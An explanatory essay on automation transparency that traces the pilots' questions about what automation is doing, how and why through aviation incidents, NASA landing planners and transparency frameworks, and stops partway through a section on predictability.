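# What automation will do, how and why: three questions a system must answer for its operators

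## What are the three questions, and why do operators ask them?

Automation transparency is the degree to which an automated system shows its operator what it is doing and will do, how, and why. The operator is the person who supervises the system and can step in, such as a pilot, a control-room worker in a nuclear plant, a driver, or the user of an AI agent (an AI model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps with little human input). The idea comes from human factors research, the study of how people work with equipment. Much of the early work concerned airliners. Computers took over a large share of the flying in the 1980s, and pilots began to report that the aircraft did things they had not expected.

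*Intervention Strategies for the Management of Human Error* (Wiener, 1993) reprints one such report, which a pilot had sent to NASA's collection of voluntary incident reports. The aircraft was approaching Atlanta, with the autopilot holding it at 5,000 feet and steering it along the localizer, the radio beam that marks the line of the runway. The captain turned a knob to preset a heading in case the crew had to break off the landing. Pushing the same knob made the autopilot hold the present heading, and the captain pushed it in slightly without noticing, so the autopilot stopped following the beam. A small text window changed from the abbreviation for tracking the localizer to the one for holding a heading, but neither pilot noticed. The main flight display looked the same, and the map was set to a 20-mile scale, too coarse to show a small drift. The aircraft drifted slowly to the right.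 The pilot who wrote the report found out only when the aircraft passed the point for starting the descent and stayed level. By then the localizer needle was at the end of its scale, and a controller was calling to warn the crew that they were drifting into the approach path of the parallel runway.

An operator in that position needs to know what the system is going to do, how it will do it, and why. A what-answer states the system's next action, which over Atlanta was to continue straight and level at 5,000 feet. A how-answer states the steps, mode or means the system will use, which here was heading hold, with the automatic landing approach no longer armed. A why-answer gives the goal, evidence and reasoning behind the action, including how the system arrived at its decision. This autopilot was holding its heading because somebody had pushed the knob. An indicator light or a line on a map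 is often enough to answer any of these questions without a sentence.

### From flying to supervising

A pilot who flies by hand seldom has to ask these three questions, because the pilot chose the action. Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, uses control theory to describe how automation changes this. A controlled system has a desired state, a means of moving toward it, and feedback, which compares the actual state with the desired one so that further correction can follow. A pilot flying by hand is part of this control loop. Automation takes over that role, and the pilot becomes a supervisor who watches for deviations and steps in when something goes wrong.

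Researchers had doubts about this job early on. Wiener and Curry (1980), in *Flight-Deck Automation*, accepted the usual prescription that machines should do the moment-to-moment control while humans stood by, but they did not believe automation would eliminate human error, and they cited many cases of poor monitoring. In 1972 an Eastern Airlines jet flew into the ground near Miami while its crew, busy with the bulb of a landing-gear light, failed to notice that the autopilot had disengaged. Another aircraft, steering itself along a programmed track, turned the wrong way over a checkpoint. The crew noticed at once, yet the aircraft turned more than 45 degrees before the pilot acted. Wiener and Curry could not tell from the brief account whether the equipment had failed, the crew had set it up badly, or the pilot had expected the wrong thing. Better equipment does not obviously help. In a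 review of later research, *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) describe an "automation conundrum" in which the more reliable the automation becomes, the less likely its supervisor is to notice critical information and intervene effectively.

Much of what the supervisor has to track is the mode, a setting that determines how the automation responds to a given input. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, give the example of an airliner in which pilots enter vertical speed and flight-path angle through the same display. A descent of 2,500 feet per minute looks almost the same on it as a descent at 2.5 degrees, and which one the aircraft flies depends on the active mode. In simpler devices, such as early word processors, the mode changed only when the user changed it.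 The flight management system, the computer that steers a modern airliner along a programmed route, also changes mode on its own, for instance when the aircraft reaches a target altitude or when the pilot's settings would put the aircraft in an unsafe condition.

Sarter and Woods attribute the 1990 crash at Bangalore partly to such a change. The pilot selected a lower altitude while the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target. Within that range, the automation was already in a mode for capturing the target altitude, and selecting a lower altitude in that mode activated OPEN DESCENT. The throttles went to idle, the automation controlled speed with the pitch of the nose, and the crew's programmed altitude limits no longer applied. Sarter and Woods argue that the pilot cannot have known how close the aircraft was to the old target, and so had no reason to expect a mode change or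 look for one. Ten seconds before impact, the crew discovered what had happened, but with the engines at idle it was too late to recover. Knowing only what the automation was doing ("descending") would have helped them little, because they had asked for a lower altitude and the danger was in how the automation was taking them there.

Human factors researchers have two further terms for what fails in such cases. Situation awareness, in the psychologist Mica Endsley's three-level account, means perceiving what is happening, understanding it, and projecting what comes next. A mental model is the operator's picture of how the system works, which the operator uses to make that projection. Norman holds that people build this picture entirely from the system's displays, their surroundings and their instructions, so poor displays lead to a poor model. Barshi, Degani and colleagues note in *Analyses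 of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents* that a user's model of an aircraft also decays with time and lack of practice, and degrades under fatigue and stress.

Sarter and Woods tested twenty airline pilots' models of their automation in a simulated flight built around events that would expose gaps. When the pilots had to abort a takeoff, 65% of them did not realize that the automatic throttle was controlling the engines, and so did not disconnect it. Only four of the twenty handled the automation completely correctly, and one of those four was following standard procedure without understanding what the automation was doing. Fourteen believed in at least one inappropriate method of leaving the automatic approach mode. Only five knew when to expect the indication that the mode for breaking off a landing had become available. This last result bears most directly on anticipation, the operator's ability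 to predict correctly what the automation will do next or would do in other circumstances. Sarter and Woods define "mode awareness" as the supervisor's ability both to track and to anticipate the automation's behavior, so it requires knowing when the mode will change as well as which mode is active.

### Surprises

An automation surprise is an action by the automation, or a failure to act, that its operator did not expect. Woods and Sarter (1998) describe how one develops in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*. A wrong entry or an indirect mode change creates a mismatch between what the crew believes the automation will do and what it is going to do. Crews generally do not detect the mismatch from the displays. They discover it when the aircraft flies past the point where it should have started down or through the altitude where it should have leveled off, which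 may leave little time to recover. Woods and Sarter find the risk greatest when the automation acts without an immediately preceding instruction, the operator's mental model has gaps, and feedback about present and future behavior is weak.

An incident from Sarter and Woods's earlier survey raises all three questions. Air traffic control had told a crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000, and the pilots had not changed the cruising altitude in the flight computer. When they reached the displayed point for starting the descent, every relevant automatic mode was engaged, but the aircraft stayed level, only because the computer still had the old altitude. While the pilots worked out why, the speed fell from 280 to 190 knots. Once they started the descent themselves, the computer made the aircraft dive at 6,000 feet per minute to get back to its calculated path, which set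 off an alert at air traffic control and pushed the aircraft to its maximum speed.

Such surprises were common. In the late 1980s Earl Wiener, a University of Miami professor who studied cockpits for NASA, spent three years following crews at two airlines that flew the Boeing 757. It was one of the first airliners with a "glass cockpit", which had computer screens in place of dials. According to the summary of *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft* (Wiener, 1989), the pilots were generally enthusiastic about the aircraft but had mixed feelings about how automation affected their workload and errors. Sarter and Woods report from the same study that about 55% of the pilots with more than a year on the 757 agreed that the automation still surprised them, and about 20% agreed that there were modes and features they did not understand.

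Sarter and Woods gave the same two statements to Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline and got similar results. Only 135 of the 887 pilots they wrote to replied, and pilots with a grievance may have been more likely to answer, so the percentages deserve some caution. The incidents the pilots described are more informative. Thirty-eight reports concerned the logic of the automatic vertical path. In 25 of them, pilots complained that they could not picture the path the computer had calculated, and so sometimes could neither anticipate nor understand what the aircraft did to follow it. Another 28 reports concerned mode changes that nobody had commanded.

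### Wiener's questions

Pilots had a few stock phrases for all this. According to aircrew folklore reported in the aviation magazine FlightGlobal, "what's it doing now?" became the most frequent remark between pilots once the glass cockpit arrived. In lecture slides, Endsley lists the same question along with "Why is it doing that?" and "Well I've never seen that before!", and blames complex systems, poor interfaces and insufficient training.

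Papers usually credit the questions to Wiener, but they differ on how many there were and where they first appeared. In 1993, Sarter and Woods listed three as the most commonly asked on the highly automated flight deck: what is it doing, why is it doing that, and what will it do next? They wrote that Wiener "likes to put" the questions that way, but cited no publication. They then added a fourth, "how in the world did we get into that mode?" Five years later, Woods and Sarter published a longer list that included complaints such as "Stop interrupting me while I am busy", and labeled it as extended from Wiener's 1989 work. Three decades after the first version, Barshi and colleagues credited all four questions to Wiener's cockpit observations and cited a 1989 report by Wiener and Curry, while other papers give the date as 1988.

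The 1993 version deserves the most weight. It is close in time to Wiener's work, Sarter and Woods had built their own survey on his, and they had no reason to claim the fourth question if he had already asked it. Most likely, Wiener condensed what pilots were saying into three questions, Sarter and Woods added the fourth, and later writers combined them.

The fourth question, "How did we get into that mode?", also uses "how" in a different sense. A proper reply is a history of inputs and mode changes, which mostly explains why the system is in that mode. A how-answer describes the means by which the system will carry out its action. Pilots at Bangalore could have used both kinds of answer. Wiener's list has no separate question about method, though "what is it doing?" can cover it when the person asking wants to know the mode.

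### From complaint to requirement

Wiener reported these as questions people ask after the system has already surprised them. The idea that the system should answer them owes much to Norman, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, San Diego. In a paper the Royal Society published in 1990, he blamed accidents on poor feedback rather than on too much automation, as critics of the time did.

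In two of Norman's cases, an autopilot compensated for a growing fault so smoothly that nobody noticed it. In 1985 a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power in its outer right engine. The autopilot countered the pull to the right until it reached its limit, and the aircraft then rolled over and fell 31,500 feet before the crew recovered it. In the other case, fuel was pouring out of one wing, and the autopilot compensated for the imbalance until the flight engineer happened to notice an odd gauge reading. Norman asks the reader to imagine that the captain had instead handed control to a first officer, who would soon have mentioned having to correct more and more. The captain would then have started to wonder why. A third case, the 1979 crash of a commuter aircraft on Cape Cod, involved no automation. The captain had become incapacitated at the controls, possibly from a fatal heart attack. The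 first officer got no reply to the required callouts but thought little of it, because this captain hardly ever replied. Norman takes this as proof that silence causes the harm, whether it comes from a machine or a colleague.

Norman's three cases and thought experiment make it plausible that silence causes accidents, but they do not establish that feedback would prevent them. Norman concedes that the information was available in all three cases. The autopilots physically turned the control wheel in plain view of the crew, and nobody paid attention. Norman also admits that designers did not yet know how to present feedback well, and cites the proliferation of cockpit alarms as an example of doing it badly. Wiener, who took up the argument in 1993, thought a message about unusual corrections would be easy enough to produce, but that it would be harder to build a system intelligent enough to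 produce the right message for a vast number of conditions, including some its designers had never thought of. Sarter and Woods attribute the trouble in their simulator results to faulty mental models as well as opaque indications, so a better indicator of the current mode would not have corrected the fourteen pilots who held wrong beliefs about how to leave it.

Charles Billings, a NASA researcher, made predictability a design principle in his 1991 guidelines for what he called human-centered automation. He reasoned that pilots are responsible for the flight, so they must be in command. To be in command, they must be able to monitor the automation, which requires some expectation of what it should be doing. Automated systems must therefore be predictable. This principle requires designers to make the automation predictable, rather than leaving pilots to learn through experience what it will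 do.

By 1993 some cockpit displays already met part of the demand. Wiener distinguishes feedback, which shows operators the effect of what they have done, from "feedforward", which shows them the future state of the system. The map display of the Boeing 757 and 767 drew a curved line ahead of the aircraft symbol to mark where the aircraft would be in 30, 60 and 90 seconds. It also displayed the route the crew had entered. Wiener once watched a crew in Atlanta prepare a flight to Miami by way of a point near Tampa called TEPEE. The captain typed TEEPE, which is a point near Waco, Texas, and the computer accepted it. The route on the map swung off to the west-southwest, and the crew saw the mistake before they left the ground. The display could not detect the error itself, but it answered the "what" question in advance by showing the pilots what the aircraft was going to do.

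The questions changed in the same way. Training guidance from the Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit, asks pilots to understand the automation well enough to answer three questions "at any time": what did I tell the aircraft to do, is it doing that, and what did I plan for it to do next? The pilot still has to find the answers. Van de Merwe and colleagues make the system responsible for providing them. In their account, a transparent system deliberately shows its user what it is doing, why, and what it will do next, which answers Wiener's three questions. The shorter formula of what, how and why has no clear originator and is best treated as a common requirement of the field.

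### Two opposite meanings of "transparent"

The word "transparency" causes some confusion because engineers use it for two nearly opposite things, which Van de Merwe and colleagues call "seeing-into" and "seeing-through". Automation transparency, as defined at the start, is the seeing-into kind, where the operator can look into the system and find out what it is doing. In seeing-through transparency, the designer tries to make the automation invisible to the user.

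The second sense, seeing-through transparency, applies where a machine stands between a person and a physical task. *System Transparency in Shared Autonomy* (Alonso and de la Puente, 2018) describes a robot exoskeleton as transparent when it follows the wearer's movements without noticeable resistance. A remote-controlled robot arm is transparent when its operator seems to touch the distant object directly, an effect that a delay in the communication link spoils. These aims are sensible for an exoskeleton but can be dangerous for a supervised system, as Norman's two autopilots show. Each was about as transparent in this sense as it could be, because it absorbed the disturbance so well that the crew felt nothing.

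Even within the seeing-into sense, definitions vary, and some describe what the system exposes. Alonso and de la Puente quote one that calls transparency a mechanism for exposing a robot's decision-making, and another, from a standards initiative of the engineering body IEEE, that requires it to be possible to discover how and why a system made a particular decision. The IEEE definition is meant for accident investigators and lawyers as well as users. Its "how" refers to how the system reached a decision, so a system could satisfy it by keeping good records, even if nobody read them until after an accident. The SAT model, a widely used scheme that sorts what an interface should disclose into three levels, also starts from what the system shows, though its purpose is the operator's understanding.

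Other definitions focus on prediction. Christopher Miller, a human factors researcher, calls transparency "essentially the opposite of unpredictability". Iden, whom Alonso and de la Puente quote, defines it as being able to anticipate the system's imminent actions from previous experience and current interaction. Alonso and de la Puente combine the two approaches and describe the most common meaning of the term as the observability and predictability of the system's behavior.

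Observability and predictability do not always occur together, however. In Norman's fuel-leak case, the turning control wheel was fully observable but helped nobody predict anything until the flight engineer spoke up. By Iden's definition, a pilot with long experience of a system might predict its behavior well from a display that shows very little. Predictability also depends on who is predicting. Barshi and colleagues give the example of the automatic trim of the Boeing 737 MAX. To its designers, the trim's response to a pull on the control column was fully determined, but it looked arbitrary to a pilot who could not tell which of several systems was moving the trim.

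## What information answers each question?

Between 2013 and 2017, researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center developed the Autonomous Constrained Flight Planner, a program that recommends where an airliner should land if it cannot continue to its destination. The planner collects weather reports, the aircraft's position and condition, and details of the terrain, airports and runways. It scores possible airports on factors such as risk, fuel, distance and facilities, and ranks them by their combined scores. In *A Human-Autonomy Teaming Approach for a Flight-Following Task*, Brandt, Lachter and colleagues give the example of a medical emergency on board, for which the planner ranks Cheyenne, Wyoming, first, although Denver is closer.

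*Developing a General Framework for Human Autonomy Teaming* (Lachter, Brandt and Shively, 2017) reproduces the planner's original display, which showed only a ranked list of airports. A pilot using it would have seen Cheyenne at the top and no reason for passing over Denver. This example is hypothetical, because by the time Brandt and colleagues described the Cheyenne recommendation, the display did show the reason, and its user was a ground operator who followed up to 30 flights and sent new routes to their pilots. But airline dispatchers already work with flight plans from software that gives them no feedback on why it chose those plans, according to NASA HAT Lab's *Contingency Management with Human Autonomy Teaming* (2018).

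### Three answers for one diversion

A full answer to the "what" question is short, for example "Divert to Cheyenne instead of continuing to Salt Lake City." (The original destination is illustrative.) The planner does not fly the aircraft, so the diversion is only a proposal until somebody accepts it.

The how-answer is longer. It might read, "Turn left now and fly direct to Cheyenne. Start down from 35,000 feet in eight minutes and make an instrument approach to runway 27. The ground operator sends the route to the cockpit by data link, and the pilot asks air traffic control to approve it." The flying details are illustrative, but the last sentence follows the procedure in the NASA study. Much of this answer needed no words. The route appeared as a gray line on the ground operator's map, and a checklist for medical emergencies listed the human's tasks in white and the automation's in blue.

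The answer to the why question has to explain why the planner chose Cheyenne over Denver: "The goal is to get the passenger to medical care. Cheyenne has a trauma center 3 nautical miles from the airport. Denver is closer to the aircraft, but its trauma center is farther from the airport. In a medical emergency, the planner gives medical facilities and arrival time more weight than the other factors, and with those weights Cheyenne scores highest." This answer gives the actual goal, some of the evidence, and the reasoning that connects them to the choice.

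The planner, as Brandt and colleagues describe it, scores the flight time and the ambulance ride separately and weights them, rather than adding them together. If the explanation were shortened to "Cheyenne gets the passenger to a hospital soonest," an operator who believed it would expect the planner always to choose the airport with the lowest total time, and sooner or later it would choose another one. The full explanation is also easier to check, because an operator who knows that the passenger is having a heart attack can ask whether a trauma center, which specializes in injuries, is the right place to go.

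The NASA team added the factors and weights partly because users of an earlier version had felt the lack of them. Battiste, Lachter and colleagues report in *Human-Automation Teaming* that five dispatchers and five airline pilots found that version useful but had significant trouble with its risk ratings. One of them was "not always sure what the tool was prioritizing: weather, distance, or time", so relied more on personal judgment. The pilots also found the planner's numerical scores misleading. The designers replaced the scores with descriptions in English and familiar quantities, such as the distance to a hospital in nautical miles.

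Brandt and colleagues then had four dispatchers and two pilots work with and without the new features. All six preferred having them, and one said that no dispatcher would be "comfortable with making a decision without knowing why". They were also more confident in the diversions they chose, averaging 7.8 on a nine-point scale with the features and 6.3 without. This is weak evidence for the why-answer in particular, because the new features included an electronic checklist as well as the weights, and even the version without them showed some reasoning about the selected airport.

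### Two meanings of "how"

The how-answer describes how the aircraft will get to Cheyenne. How the planner chose Cheyenne belongs in the why-answer, even when the question is worded "How did the planner arrive at Cheyenne?" Ordinary English and much of the research use "how" for both.

The difference is easy to see in the Emergency Landing Planner, the earlier NASA program from which the researchers developed this one. According to Lachter and colleagues, it considers every runway within 150 miles, treats bad weather and terrain as obstacles, and searches for a path to each runway. It then evaluates the risk of each path and presents an ordered list, all in under ten seconds. For each leg of a path, it calculates a probability of success:

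P(leg) = [P(stable) × P(weather)ˢ]ᴰ

P(stable) is the probability of success per nautical mile in stable flight, and P(weather) is the same probability in light weather. D is evidently the length of the leg and S the severity of the weather. Multiplying the probabilities for the legs gives the probability for the route. The program makes similar calculations for the approach, using cloud ceiling and visibility, and for the runway, using its length, width and surface and the crosswind.

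Suppose P(stable) is 0.9999 and P(weather) is 0.9995. A 100-mile leg in clear air then has a 99% chance of success, a 200-mile leg in clear air has a 98% chance, and a 100-mile leg through weather of severity 3 has an 85% chance. The program would therefore rank the longer flight in clear air above the shorter one through the storm.

A pilot who understood all this would know why one airport outranked another, but would still need the route to know which way to turn and when to start down. The complete route on a map would show the pilot how to get there, but not why the program had chosen that airport.

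### How researchers divide the information

Most researchers who have listed what an automated system should disclose started from trust or teamwork rather than the three questions. Their categories overlap with the questions but seldom match them.

The oldest of the common schemes comes from John Lee and Katrina See, who in 2004 named three things an operator should know in order to trust automation to the right degree: its purpose, process and performance. Performance is what the automation does and how well, including its past record. Process is how its algorithms work, and purpose is why its designers built it. These categories resemble what, how and why, but they describe the system as a whole, whereas the three answers describe a particular action. The planner's purpose is to help people choose a place to land, which does not explain a choice between Cheyenne and Denver. Process covers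 how the planner decides, not how it will act. A complete account of all three would help an operator build a mental model of the planner, but the operator would not learn from it that the aircraft is about to turn left.

In *Being Transparent about Transparency* (2013), Lyons, then at the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research, objected that researchers had limited transparency to explanations of a robot's behavior. He proposed that a robot should convey four "models" of itself and its surroundings. The intentional model covers why people built the robot and its general principles of behavior, such as whether it might ever override a human instruction. The task model covers its current task, goals, progress, capabilities and errors. The analytical model covers how it makes decisions, and the environment model covers conditions such as terrain, weather and time limits. Two further models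 concern the humans. The teamwork model covers who is responsible for what, and the other covers the human's state, such as fatigue or overload.

Lyons's task model contains most of the what-answer and the how-answer, and some of the why-answer. In his example, a search-and-rescue robot has hovered over one spot for a long time. This makes sense to an operator who knows the robot is checking a victim for signs of life, but suggests a fault to one who knows it should be returning to base. A single line of status information can therefore give the current step and explain the behavior. The analytical model belongs to the why-answer. Lyons points out that an operator who knows a robot relies on ground sensors can take over its navigation after learning that the sensors have been compromised.

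The scheme that has dominated human factors research on the subject is the SAT model, short for situation awareness-based agent transparency. Jessie Chen and her colleagues introduced it in 2014 for military systems in which people work with robots and planning software. They based it partly on Endsley's three levels of situation awareness, so that each level of disclosure would support one level of the operator's awareness. Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, describe the levels as follows:

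- Level 1 is the system's current state, goals, intentions and plans, which help the operator perceive what it is doing.
- Level 2 is its reasoning, including the constraints it takes into account, which helps the operator comprehend its behavior.
- Level 3 is its projection of future states, the consequences it predicts, its likelihood of success and the uncertainty of these projections, which help the operator project what will happen.

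Endsley's levels build on each other, but Chen and colleagues treat their SAT levels as independent. SAT level 2 corresponds well to the why-answer, except that the goal is in level 1. Level 1 also combines the what-answer with the how-answer, because it includes the plan, which covers both the action and the steps. An experiment that adds level 2 to level 1 therefore tests the effect of adding reasons, but comparing SAT levels cannot separate the effect of "what" from that of "how".

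Another common trio is observability, predictability and directability. In 2016 the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the Pentagon, listed a lack of these qualities and of auditability among the barriers to trust in autonomous systems. Of the three, only observability describes information on a display. The *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* (McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues, 2018) divides observability into the automation's reliability, what it is doing and its intentions, and lists predictability separately. Predictability might result from good answers. Directability is the operator's power to change what the system does. The later version of the NASA planner provided this through sliders, so an operator who cared more about arrival time than about medical facilities could change the weights and run the search again. The operator needs the answer to the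 "why" question to know which slider to move, but the slider is a control and does not answer any of the three questions.

The last scheme comes from the philosophy of action, where Élisabeth Pacherie divides the intentions behind a human action into three levels. A distal intention sets a goal in advance, a proximal intention fits it to the present situation, and a motor intention guides the detailed movements. In *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian (2022) propose that AI systems give their operators access to the distal and proximal levels. They hope this would restore the operator's sense of agency, the feeling of controlling an action and its effects, which automation often weakens. That aim differs from helping operators predict what the system will do. Pagliari and colleagues note that a feeling of control can be illusory, so a display might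 strengthen the feeling without improving the operator's predictions.

For the Cheyenne flight, the distal intention is to get the passenger to medical care, the proximal intention is to turn toward Cheyenne now, and the motor level consists of the movements of the control surfaces. This arrangement reveals a problem with the three questions, because the same statement can answer any of them. "We are landing at Cheyenne" answers "what" if the pilot asks about the diversion, "why" if the pilot asks about the left turn, and "how" if the question is how the passenger will reach a hospital. A designer therefore has to decide which action the answers are about before sorting information into them. Pacherie's hierarchy also leaves out evidence, such as the 3 miles between the airport and the trauma center, which is a reason for the plan but isn't part of any level of intention.

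The table shows where the parts of each scheme fit best.

| Scheme | What-answer | How-answer | Why-answer | No clear place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and See | Performance (current action) | None | Process; purpose, but only for the system as a whole | Performance (past record) |
| Lyons | Task model (current task) | Task model (steps); teamwork model (level of automation) | Analytical model; goals; environment model, as evidence | Capabilities and errors; the human's state |
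| SAT model | Level 1 (action) | Level 1 (plan) | Level 1 (goal); level 2 | Level 3 |
| Observability, predictability, directability | Observability | Observability | Observability, if it extends to reasons | Predictability; directability |
| Pacherie's intentions | Proximal | Proximal; motor | Distal, without the evidence | None |

### Outcomes and uncertainty

The largest item in the last column is SAT level 3, which covers what will happen as a result of the system's next action, while Wiener's question "what will it do next?" is about the action itself. In the Cheyenne case, level 3 information might read "Landing in 28 minutes, with a one-in-ten chance that a thunderstorm closes the airport first" (both figures are illustrative). The landing time and the chance of closure are neither actions nor methods.

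A projected outcome can be a reason for a choice. The Emergency Landing Planner ranks routes by their estimated chance of success, so the projected outcome is the main reason for its choice and belongs in the why-answer. But some outcomes have little to do with the choice. The airline will want to know if the passengers will miss their connections in Cheyenne, but connections count for little in a medical emergency, so a why-answer that left them out would still be accurate. Lachter and colleagues' design for a general software "teammate" lists predicted outcomes, reasoning and confidence level as three separate items. It also lets the operator ask "what if?" and compare option A with option B. Answering "What if the passenger could wait another hour?" requires anticipation, because no account of the current plan answers it directly.

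Uncertainty is harder to place because it can affect every answer. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by an expert committee of the US science academies, adopts a division into four kinds by Endsley and her co-author Debra Jones. Applied to the Cheyenne flight, with illustrative details, they are:

- Uncertainty about the data: the latest weather report from Cheyenne is 50 minutes old.
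- Uncertainty about what the data mean: the crew's description fits more than one medical condition.
- Uncertainty about the projection: the storm may or may not reach the airport before the aircraft does.
- Uncertainty about the decision: even if everything goes as planned, Cheyenne may not turn out to be the best choice for the passenger.

The first two weaken the evidence in the why-answer. The third affects both the expected outcome and the how-answer, because a storm could force a different approach. The fourth concerns the recommendation. It therefore makes more sense to attach uncertainty to the statement it qualifies than to treat it as a fourth question. Projected outcomes, however, need their own place when they played no part in the decision.

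### The dispute over the SAT levels

In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, a study for the US Department of Energy's program on aging nuclear plants, Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) call SAT the most ambitious formulation of seeing-into transparency but criticize it at length. They repeat Skraaning and Jamieson's earlier complaints that the model's foundations are weak and that its content and structure are ambiguous. They also find that interfaces built on the model place the same content at different levels, sometimes within a single design. Even interfaces from the laboratory that developed SAT differ from one another. Bhaskara and colleagues independently noticed the same inconsistencies.

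In one interface that Chen and colleagues describe, the level 1 information is hard to distinguish from the reasoning that level 2 is meant to add. The interface was for a simulated robotic mule that carried supplies for an infantry squad. The version with only level 1 information already showed the strongest current influence on the robot's reasoning. Level 2 added the top "motivator" behind its actions, such as saving time or resources.

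The experiments also differed in what they added at level 3, which in the model includes both projections and uncertainty. For the mule, the researchers added projections as level 3 and then tested uncertainty as a separate, fourth step. They drew uncertainty as a halo around the icons for what the robot perceived in its surroundings, which is level 1 information. In an earlier experiment by Mercado and colleagues on a planning program, level 3 added uncertainty information, according to a passage that the National Academies quote.

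Skraaning and colleagues conclude that these differences limit what the experiments can reveal about the model. Two studies may produce different results about the value of level 3 because they displayed different information. Some of the variation is defensible, since a robotic mule and a route planner have different things to disclose, and Chen and colleagues present SAT as a way to organize the information an operator needs, which leaves designers some freedom over the display. Chen and colleagues also argue that varying the elements of a display one by one lets them identify which information helps most. That is a good reason to report results by element, but the level numbers then add little. The criticism matters less when SAT is used as a design checklist, because a designer who shows goals, reasons, projections and uncertainty loses nothing by putting one of them at the wrong level.

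### Real-time transparency and later explanation

The National Academies' committee divides system transparency into two parts by time. "Display transparency" gives the operator a real-time understanding of what the system is doing, as part of situation awareness. "Explainability" provides, in retrospect, the logic, process, factors or reasoning behind an action or recommendation. The committee expects that operators under time pressure will rely mainly on the display for their decisions, and that explanations will mostly improve their mental models for the next occasion, although both can affect a decision directly when there is time to take them in.

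This only approximately matches the division between what- and how-answers on one side and why-answers on the other. Operators can ask any of the three questions about the present or the past. For example, "What is it doing?" and "What did it do?" require the same kind of information at different times. Goals are also part of the why-answer, yet the committee lists them among the things most schemes for real-time displays include.

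The weights on the NASA planner's display explain a choice the planner has already made, because it used them to rank the airports, but the operator sees them before the aircraft turns and can still change the decision. The committee notes in a footnote that an explanation comes after the system has made its decision, but that the system can present it with the decision or even beforehand if it anticipates that the user will want to know. The operator needs the reason before the action, but it can come after the system has made its choice.

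Computer scientists who work on explainable AI make a further distinction that is easy to confuse with this one. According to Skraaning and colleagues, some of them reserve "transparent" for models that people can interpret by design. An opaque model, such as a deep neural network, needs a "post hoc" explanation, which developers produce with a separate technique, such as building a simplified copy of the model or estimating which inputs most influenced its output. "Post hoc" here describes how the explanation is produced, not when the operator sees it. A post hoc explanation could appear on a screen before the system acts, and an investigator could read an interpretable model's rules a year after an accident.

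The NASA planner is interpretable. Its screen shows the weights it uses in its calculation, and the operator can change them and watch the ranking change. Even for such a system, printing out the whole calculation would not be a good way to answer the why question. Early expert systems such as MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s, explained their conclusions by tracing the rules they had applied. The National Academies' committee credits these traces with improving trust and insight, but finds that they rested on a narrow idea of what people want from an explanation. For deep learning, the committee doubts that a full causal explanation is possible.

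## What does an operator need in order to predict an automated system?

An operator can predict a machine without knowing everything about it. Most drivers know little about brake hydraulics but can still say what the pedal will do. The hard part for the designer is working out which details the operator doesn't need. Researchers in aviation, robotics and automated planning have each given a formal answer, based on different assumptions about people.

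### States that look alike

Degani and Heymann, in *Pilot-Autopilot Interaction*, treat a machine as a set of states with transitions between them. An event, such as the press of a button, triggers a transition, often only if some condition holds. The operator's mental model has the same form, but it leaves out some conditions and combines several machine states into one.

Their simplest example has five states. The operator presses a button in state 1, and the machine moves to state 5 by one of several paths. If condition C1 is true, it passes through state 2. If C1 is false, it passes through state 3, and a second condition, C2, determines whether it also passes through state 4. The operator has to reach state 5 while avoiding state 2, which could be as harmful as deploying the thrust reversers in flight. The operator must therefore know about C1 but can safely ignore C2.

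An operator who has never heard of C1 expects the button to work every time. An indicator light for C1 would not help, because this operator could not connect it to anything the machine does. An operator who knows about C1 but has no light also cannot reliably predict whether the button will work. Reliable prediction therefore requires both an adequate model of the machine and an adequate display.

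A coarse model is adequate if all the machine states that look alike to the operator also respond alike to the same event, in every way that matters for the task. If two look-alike states respond differently, no operator can predict the response reliably, however skilled or attentive. Degani and Heymann make the argument with diagrams, but it is easy to put in symbols. Let s and t be any two states of the machine, and let view(s) be everything the operator can see or remember about s. Let response(s, e) be what the machine does, as far as the task is concerned, when event e occurs in state s. The requirement is then:

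If view(s) = view(t), then response(s, e) = response(t, e) for every event e.

### An autopilot that fails the test

Degani and Heymann apply this reasoning to the autopilot of a modern airliner. In their example, the aircraft is climbing from 5,000 feet to a selected altitude of 9,000. At 7,000 feet, the autopilot switches itself into "Capture" mode and begins to level off gradually. The altitude at which it switches varies with the climb rate and other factors, and the pilot does not know it in advance.

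An aircraft is climbing through 8,500 feet, and its autopilot has begun to capture the target altitude, when a controller tells the crew to descend. If the pilot dials in 8,000 feet, the aircraft descends to 8,000 and levels off. If the pilot dials in 6,000, the aircraft keeps climbing indefinitely. The autopilot accepts a new altitude above the point where the capture began, but abandons the capture if the new altitude is below that point.

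One crew reported this behavior to NASA after it happened on a climb to 27,000 feet. They were passing 26,500 feet when the controller cleared them down to 24,000. The autopilot was already in Capture mode when the first officer selected the new altitude, and the aircraft kept climbing at about 300 feet per minute. No warning sounded, and neither pilot noticed the slight climb. They were at 28,500 feet when the controller asked for their altitude.

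Although these cases involve different knob settings, for some settings the display does not let even a pilot who knows the rule tell them apart. Suppose that on two flights the aircraft is at 8,500 feet, climbing to 9,000, and the pilot dials in 7,500. On the first flight the capture began at 7,000 feet, so the aircraft descends to 7,500. On the second, with a gentler climb, it began at 7,800, so the aircraft climbs away from 7,500. (The figures for the second flight are illustrative.) Before the pilot touches the knob, both cockpits show the same mode, altitude and target, even though the two aircraft will respond differently to the same setting.

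Neither the manual nor the training mentioned the rule, and Degani and Heymann say that almost no pilots knew it. Teaching it would not have been enough, because the pilot would also have had to notice the automatic mode change as it happened and read the altitude at that moment, which the display did not keep. Degani and Heymann conclude that the interface has to change. It could show the altitude at which the capture began, leaving the pilot to work out the consequence, or indicate directly whether the aircraft will capture the new altitude.

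### How good can a prediction be?

The same example allows a calculation of how often even an ideal operator would be right. For each thing the display can show, the best strategy is to predict whichever action most often follows it. The operator's accuracy is then the average success of these best guesses, weighted by how often each display appears:

best accuracy = Σ P(d) × max P(a | d)

Here d is a display, a is an action, the sum runs over all displays, and the maximum picks the most likely action for each one.

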